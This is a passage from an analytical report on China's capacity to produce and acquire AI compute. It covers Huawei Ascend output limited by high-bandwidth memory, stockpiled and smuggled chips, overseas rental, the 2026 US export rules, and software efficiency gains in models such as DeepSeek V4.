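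Other customers compete for the rest. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7 nm lines as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. The company as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

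### Why high-bandwidth memory became the limit

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in computers. The manufacturer etches holes through each die and fills them with copper so signals can travel vertically. It grinds the wafers to about a twentieth of a millimetre, stacks eight or more dies and joins them with tiny beads of solder. Dies this thin crack and warp easily, and one bad die or joint can ruin the stack.

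China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, loses most of its HBM silicon during production. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, estimates that 35% of its HBM dies pass wafer testing and 70% of its eight-high stacks survive assembly, so only about 25% of the silicon becomes usable memory. If each layer contributes equally to assembly losses, 59% of twelve-high stacks would survive, and the usable share would fall to about 20%.

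CXMT also has good commercial reasons to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM so expensive that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's stock market prospectus includes no HBM project. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway.

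The United States banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every logic die, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM. They also report that Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines. The request is useful evidence of what China lacks, because Chinese officials know their own shortages better than foreign analysts do, though they may have asked only for what they thought they could get.

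CXMT is behind schedule on HBM. It had aimed to launch HBM3, the generation Nvidia adopted in 2022, in the first half of 2026, but had not yet ordered mass production when Wccftech published *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without saying who made it.

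Smaller Chinese producers will not fill the gap soon. JHICC makes an older generation, HBM2E, in limited quantities for testing and niche uses, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Huawei denies reports, collected in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), that it is building DRAM factories with the memory maker SwaySure. Huawei plans to present an HBM design in February 2027 with twice the data-connection density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, but TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that it is unclear how close the design is to production.

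### Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output

Because memory is the limit, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the memory available. For each source of memory,

processors = usable memory × Huawei's share ÷ memory per processor

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends. It then converts the processors into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, at 8-bit precision where the processor supports it.

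| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power DRAM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stocks and earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The Chinese HBM estimate requires the most assumptions. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a processor, so much of the 2026 expansion doesn't add to that year's processor output. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also assumes Huawei gets everything from XMC, a smaller maker in Wuhan, whose output it sets at a tenth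 of CXMT's. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's production in a similar way, assuming Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.

By this method, Nvidia makes 5.9 million processors in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia processor is equivalent to nearly four H100s, while the average Huawei Ascend is equivalent to about 0.6. Nvidia's total is 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's is 0.88 million, less than 4% as much. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's total reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Well over a third of Huawei's total comes from 910Cs with foreign memory.

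The 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could raise its production to about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. But Nvidia would be approaching 100 million by then, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much as Nvidia.

The overall count is fairly trustworthy. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 Ascends for 2025 is close to the market research firm IDC's count of 812,000, reported in *华为“韬定律”新进展* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million in 2026. The figure for Ascends with Chinese HBM is less reliable, because if Huawei's unnamed supplier turns out to be foreign, the true number for 2026 could be close to zero.

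Even a tiny share of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power. A million H100-equivalents is three times as many as the example run needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. By 2028, Huawei could therefore supply enough processors with only Chinese memory for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, if those processors worked together about as well as Nvidia's.

### From scarce memory to weaker processors

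Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2028, and the weakness of Huawei's processors to matter more. It splits the gap between the two companies, with Huawei using only Chinese HBM, into two factors:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte

The two factors multiply to a gap of nearly 200-fold in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100-fold in 2028 (11 × 9). The first factor shrinks because of CXMT's new capacity and better yields. The second grows because Nvidia gets denser transistors from TSMC and plans to increase computing power per gigabyte of memory. Huawei could also increase computing power per gigabyte, but it would need more logic dies per processor, and SMIC's wafer supply might then become the limit.

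The estimate for 2028 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra processor will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes each, but early reports said a terabyte. In that case, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many processors, and the gap would be closer to 25-fold than 100-fold. More recent reports suggest that Nvidia is considering less memory, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

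Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which processors can read their data. By this measure, its output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes answers, so Huawei is less far behind in running models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

In September 2026, Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027 (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*). Based on the old schedule, Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best processor to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. The 960DT should be twice as fast as the 950, which would cut the ratio to about nine.

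But a faster processor will not necessarily increase the total computing power Huawei can produce. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026. With the same supply of memory, Huawei could make a third as many processors, each twice as fast, so total computing power would fall by a third. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up when it announced the new schedule.

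Epoch AI also estimated an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in one forecast it cites, and use 30% of them for HBM. HBM capacity would then be 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still fewer than Nvidia makes in 2026. The Huawei figure is rough because it depends on guesses about the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications.

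### Where other estimates differ

Patel and colleagues' figure of 250,000 to 300,000 processors with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the agreement adds little confidence because Epoch AI took its wafer figures from the same firm. The two sources' totals differ more. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered ordinary memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei planned to use it in about half of its 2026 processors.

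Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that CXMT would switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2026. Doubling the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's model for that year would raise Huawei's output only from 3.8% to about 4.3% of Nvidia's. CXMT's delays make the higher figure hard to believe for 2026, though it could be right in 2027.

Estimates that start from logic dies are much more favorable to China. American Affairs forecasts that Chinese factories will be able to make nearly 100,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026. It cites a calculation by the analyst TP Huang that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would give 3 million AI chips a year. But 100,000 wafers is one month's capacity, so a full year at that rate would give 36 million dies, enough for 18 million Ascends with two dies each. At the speed of the Ascend 950, they would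 equal about 9 million H100s, or 40% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

China could not reach that figure soon. Its factories would have to stop making advanced phone chips, and if every processor used HBM, Huawei would need 75 times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Chinese makers to produce in 2026. The estimates disagree mainly about which input would run out first, and evidence from late 2026 suggests it would be memory. Logic matters more for the 950PR, because CXMT already makes the type of memory it uses in volume.

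### Larger clusters, cheap power, ordinary memory and stacked logic

Huawei partly makes up for weak processors by connecting more of them. Nvidia's fastest network joins 72 processors in a rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384. Huawei's Atlas 950 system should join up to 8,192, though the machine that Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024. Huawei's advantage is smaller than these counts suggest, because all the processors in Nvidia's rack can send data to one another at full speed simultaneously. In the Atlas 950, data between distant processors passes through several shared links, which can become congested. Software can keep most of the traffic between nearby processors, but Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

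A larger cluster lets a developer use more processors on one job, but it does not increase the number that SMIC and CXMT can supply, and it uses more electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performs about 300 × 10^15 operations a second and draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable 72-processor rack. The Nvidia rack performs about 180 × 10^15 operations a second, so Huawei's system uses about 2.4 times as much energy per operation.

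China has ample electricity to run less efficient processors. Even at 2.5 times the H100's energy per operation, Huawei's entire 2026 output would draw about 3.3 gigawatts, little more than 1% of the power that Goujon and colleagues expect China to have available for data centres by 2030. Cheap power lowers the cost of running these processors, but China has far too few of them to use its spare electricity.

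Ordinary memory helps more, because it allows more processors to be built. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. This matters little when a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. It matters more when the model writes its answer, because the processor has to keep rereading the model's parameters from memory. A cut-off actor could use processors with ordinary memory to read prompts and save its HBM for training and for writing answers. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't extend this approach to later processors, but Huawei could change them if the shortage got worse.

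Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It started with a phone processor in 2026 and reports 54% more transistors in the same footprint. The first Ascend to use LogicFolding should arrive in 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser dies in 2028.

The yield formula shows why Huawei began with phones. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, the defect density is about 0.26 per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. When a factory bonds whole wafers, both dies in a pair must be good, which happens 49% of the time for the phone dies and less than 2% for the large ones. Testing the dies first avoids much of this waste, but the factory must then place them one at a time. Large stacks are also harder to cool. Stacking could increase the compute per gigabyte, which Epoch AI expects to matter more by 2028, but each processor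 would use more of SMIC's wafers.

### The imported machines behind Chinese chips

A processor with Chinese logic and memory can still depend on imports. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has secured enough of ASML's DUV machines to print about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. Chinese firms have also stockpiled Japanese and Dutch equipment, often in the months between a new American rule and the matching Japanese and Dutch rules. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei gets even the switches in its clusters from TSMC, through shell companies.

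Memory makers depend on imports too. China can no longer buy machines for etching the vertical holes in HBM from America's Lam Research, but it can still buy them from Tokyo Electron. Japan's DISCO sells the machines that thin the wafers, and the Austrian firm EV Group and the Dutch firm Besi sell bonding machines suitable for stacked logic. Export controls cover few of these machines. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers provided about 27% of Besi's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese substitutes are appearing, including a bonding machine that Naura announced in March 2026.

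Some of CXMT's knowledge also came from abroad. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led Qimonda's early-stage development. Wang and colleagues credit Kuesters and other recruits with supplying the tacit knowledge that the documents lacked. CXMT still took nearly a decade to make an annual profit.

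CXMT has made progress since losing access to American equipment in January 2025. In September 2026 it announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. This is good evidence that a memory maker can survive an American embargo while it has stockpiles and Japanese suppliers, but much weaker evidence about how it would fare if Japan and the Netherlands joined the embargo.

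American Affairs expects that by 2028 new Chinese factories will be able to operate with half their tools made in China. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035. Both would be large gains from today's level, but a production line that lacks even one essential machine can't make chips. By the strict standard of autarky, China makes no 7 nm AI processors in 2026. Under a full embargo, Huawei could use its stocks and whatever its suppliers' existing machines produced before they failed. It would then have to wait for Chinese lithography to reach 7 nm, which is unlikely before the early to mid-2030s even with today's access to foreign parts.

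## Stockpiles, smuggling and rented computing

Huawei is the main modern example of a chip programme under embargo, but foreign companies made much of the silicon in its processors. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading processor of 2025, revealed logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese AI developers have also bought, smuggled and rented Nvidia processors on a large scale. The Soviet bloc's covert imports were mostly samples and single machines, whereas China has obtained foreign parts by the million. An estimate of what China could do alone has to exclude the contribution of these foreign chips.

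### Huawei's stockpile of dies and memory

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI values the wafers Huawei bought in 2024 at roughly $500 million. The dies were enough for two years of production. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. The 910C takes two dies and the older 910B takes one, so all these processors would have needed fewer than 2.9 million dies even if one in five packages failed. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but Huawei did not yet depend on them, which gave SMIC time to improve its process. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026 and SMIC to be ready to replace them.

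Memory has been harder to replace. Chinese firms could buy HBM legally until the United States announced controls on 2 December 2024, and suppliers had until 31 December to comply fully. In that month Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks. A 910C takes eight, so Samsung's shipments held enough memory for 875,000 processors, more than the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. Chinese firms ended up with about 13 million foreign stacks in total.

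Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks of this memory left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those lost in failed packages. With similar losses, the remaining stacks would supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

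These 430,000 processors and the 80,000 that use HBM smuggled in 2026 make up a third of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects that year and provide about two fifths of their computing power. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of this estimate, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. The 430,000 910Cs contain about 55 million gigabytes of it, while the 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM contain 23 million gigabytes. Chinese suppliers would have to more than triple their supply in 2027 just to replace the foreign memory. CXMT's planned expansion would probably be enough, but the company is already behind schedule.

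Even so, Huawei's output may not collapse. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, but it lasted longer, and Huawei can fall back on processors with ordinary memory.

### Foreign processors by channel

The United States has tightened its limits on AI chips several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and revised it a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing power Chinese companies obtained through each channel, roughly to the end of 2025.

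| Channel | Processors | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, bought before the October 2022 rule | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 and H800, bought before the October 2023 rule | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| Nvidia H20, bought before the April 2025 rule | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD processors, bought legally | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled processors | not given | 452,000 |
| Processors rented abroad | not given | 1,026,000 |
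| Huawei Ascends | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese processors | 1,195,000 | 203,000 |

After each rule, Nvidia designed a processor for China that stayed within the new limits. The H800 had a slower network connection than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the 2022 rule had little effect on Chinese buyers. The 2023 rule, which led to the H20, was much stricter. Chinese companies bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but got only twice as much arithmetic from them. The H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, though, so it runs models better than you would expect from its rating.

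In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports. During this pause in H20 supply, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of rated computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Huawei's processors relied on foreign memory, so its lead was not a sign of independence.

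The estimates in the table add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Foreign processors and Ascends supplied 93% of the total, and nearly all of the Ascends used foreign HBM. Other Chinese processors supplied the remaining 7%. ChinaTalk separately arrived at about 2.8 million by working backwards from the models that Chinese companies train and run.

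### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling than ChinaTalk does, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power inside China and 3% of the world's.

Publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. A plea deal in a much smaller case concerns 1,776 H100s. Most of the allegations have not yet been proven in court.

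Epoch AI combines two calculations. The first starts with the alleged cases, discounts them for errors and failed deliveries, and then scales up for undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The first result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's lower figure is well within Epoch AI's range, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on the same study by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank.

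Customs records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the alleged cases, the difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the central estimate. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, studied six months of government records and concluded that its own count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low. The evidence therefore makes a total well below 300,000 unlikely but does little to establish an upper limit.

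Smuggled processors are also somewhat less useful to their owners than legal ones, because Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters. ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

### Renting processors abroad

Chinese companies got more computing power by renting than by smuggling, and American rules generally permitted renting until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates the rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide, from 600,000 to 1.8 million, because cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. Much of the capacity is in Southeast Asia, in data centres with newer Nvidia processors than China could import.

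Distance from China should do little to hinder Chinese developers' large training runs in these data centres, because training involves constant traffic between processors in the same data centre but very little between the data centre and the developer's office. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible, because signals take too long to travel to and from China. However, Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on an American cloud in the United States. China's own limits on sending data abroad are probably a greater obstacle than distance.

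Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Grace Blackwell processors, which Nvidia may not sell to China. An export lawyer told the site that some of this training may have happened abroad. If so, the performance of Chinese models is poor evidence of what developers could do with the processors located in China, let alone with Chinese-made processors.

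### The rules and sales of 2026

In January 2026 the United States partly reopened the legal channel. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this would allow 787,000 to 1 million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million.

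IFP thought a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. That multiple now looks too high. An H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so a million of them would only slightly exceed the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI later estimated for Huawei.

Actual sales were far smaller. In July a senior American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 processors, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

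China's isolation in 2026 was partly its own choice. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation processors in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is at most about 90,000 processors, equivalent to a tenth of Huawei's computing output for the year. Technopolis News reports that China had been refusing most deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing prefers to build demand for its own chip industry.

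In November 2026 the United States acted to restrict the rental of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips that they know a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

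The rule's threshold for "significant" is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, compared with the 330,000 needed for the example run of 10^27 FLOP.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, Technopolis News reports. At about $40,000 each, that equals 1.1 to 1.5 million processors, all several times as fast as Huawei's. Not all of them would have served Chinese customers, but the forecast suggests that, without the rule, rental could soon have supplied more computing power than Huawei's factories. It is too early to tell how well the rule will work.

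### Why stocks and flows behave differently

A stockpile delays the effect of export controls. Huawei's foreign dies and memory postponed its shortages by a year or two, which gave SMIC and CXMT time to expand. But a fixed stockpile matters less each year as everyone else buys more. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a stockpile equal to 10% of this year's sales would equal 4% of next year's and less than 2% of the following year's. Without new supply, an actor relying on a stockpile would eventually fall another year behind every year.

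A steady leak weakens a control for as long as it continues. If a follower always obtains the same share of what the leader obtains, the lag formula becomes

lag = log(1 ÷ follower's share) ÷ log(leader's yearly growth factor)

and the lag stays constant. With a share of 3%, about the smuggled share of the world's computing power, and growth of 2.5-fold a year, the follower would stay 3.8 years behind even if it made no chips itself. The leak has to grow with the market to have this effect. If smugglers brought in the same number of chips every year, the leak would lose importance much as a stockpile does. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, so it had been keeping up. The US has since disrupted several major operations.

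Rented computing is China's largest source of computing power, by ChinaTalk's estimate. It is also the least secure, because a cloud company can end a customer's access in a day, while smuggled processors keep working for years after the police arrest the smugglers.

Epoch AI has estimated what Huawei could produce if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. It would involve nearly 2.7 billion gigabytes, about 13 times the whole stockpile of 2024, and would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. That is still only about 11% of Nvidia's output, because Huawei's processors provide much less computing power per gigabyte. At 2.5-fold annual growth, moving from 1%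 to 11% of the leader's output would cut a follower's lag from five years to about 2.4.

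## Training good models on fewer and weaker chips

Better software lets a developer with few chips get more capability out of each one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures the benefit as a multiplier on hardware:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, a developer can train a model in the same time with a third as many chips. Chinese developers have become very good at finding such savings, but they have not done so while cut off from the rest of the world.

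### How software stands in for hardware

Many recent models save calculation by using only part of themselves at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of small subnetworks called experts, and each token, a word or piece of a word, passes through only a few of them. A common approximation for the calculation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

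where parameters are the numbers that a model learns. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which works out at about 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. With every parameter active, the same training would have taken 33 times as much.

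That comparison overstates the saving, because a much smaller conventional model could match the sparse one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that the real saving is about twofold. The method also doesn't save memory, which Chinese chipmakers lack most, because the chips still have to hold every expert.

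Other parts of V4 do save memory. A model normally keeps a record of all the text it has processed, and this record gets very large in long documents. V4 compresses it. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% as much memory for the record as its predecessor, and 27% as much arithmetic for each new token.

Developers also save memory by storing numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the space each number takes and speeds up the calculation. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit format called FP8 and stores V4's experts in 4 bits. How much this helps depends on the chip. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) points out that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8, so DeepSeek converts its models to a different 8-bit format to run them there. The newer Ascend 950 supports FP8.

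Distillation can save far more compute if a stronger model already exists. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The teacher can be domestic. For V4, DeepSeek trained its own specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. But a developer that distils only its own models also needs compute to train the teachers.

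### How fast the methods improve

According to Epoch AI, published estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of the computation needed to train a model to a given performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures something similar, after combining many tests into one scale of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers running models rather than training them, and infers efficiency gains from the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

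| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | not given | 2–6-fold |
| The Price of Progress | about 3-fold | not given |
| A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks | 4–5-fold | 1–10-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | about 10-fold | 2–50-fold |
| MIRI, catching up only | about 20-fold | 2–200-fold |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Epoch AI's guess is higher, partly because it tries to include the refinement of models after their main training, which most studies leave out. The underlying data are poor because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Threefold to tenfold a year is a reasonable working range, but the true rate could lie outside it.

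The rate of software progress greatly affects how long an actor with limited compute would take to reach a fixed goal. Suppose it can manage 10^25 FLOP and wants a model as good as one that took 10^27. If better software cut the compute needed tenfold a year, software alone would close the gap in two years. At threefold a year it would take just over four years, and at twofold more than six and a half.

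A cut-off actor might also get less than the average rate, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from small language models and measured how much more calculation the models then needed. Together, the components they tested reduced the calculation needed by less than tenfold, while an earlier study had attributed a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to algorithms. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the calculation to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one.

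Extrapolating to larger runs, they attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured logarithmically, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Tadepalli calculates that everything else improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold over those eleven years, or 9% a year.

Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23, a factor of 100,000. They also left out most of the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the recent progress. Models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

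For China, the finding matters mainly as a warning about future methods. Chinese developers already train at around 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to benefit from the Transformer. But a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP would gain little from a method that helps only at 10^28, and its small experiments might not reveal the method's value.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Reports that a model uses Chinese chips may refer to pre-training, post-training or inference. Pre-training builds a model from scratch on trillions of tokens. Post-training refines it, usually with much less computation. Inference is running the finished model.

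Chinese chips do best at inference. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C achieved about 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. According to a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei processors, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that ratio reasonable for inference and estimate that the processors could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's users. For training, they think one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips.

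Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, so one slow or faulty machine holds up the rest. In August 2025, news outlets reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a single successful training run of its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. They attributed the failure to unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

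It is less clear which chips trained V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. Reuters reported that Ascends did some of the training, but Huawei did not say at which stage. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers checked their low-level programs against hand-written CUDA versions and matched their compiler to CUDA's tools. At least one program uses a memory feature described in Nvidia's CUDA manual. A method for hiding communication delays, which they tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Though circumstantial, this evidence makes it likely that Nvidia chips did most of the pre-training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also think that DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

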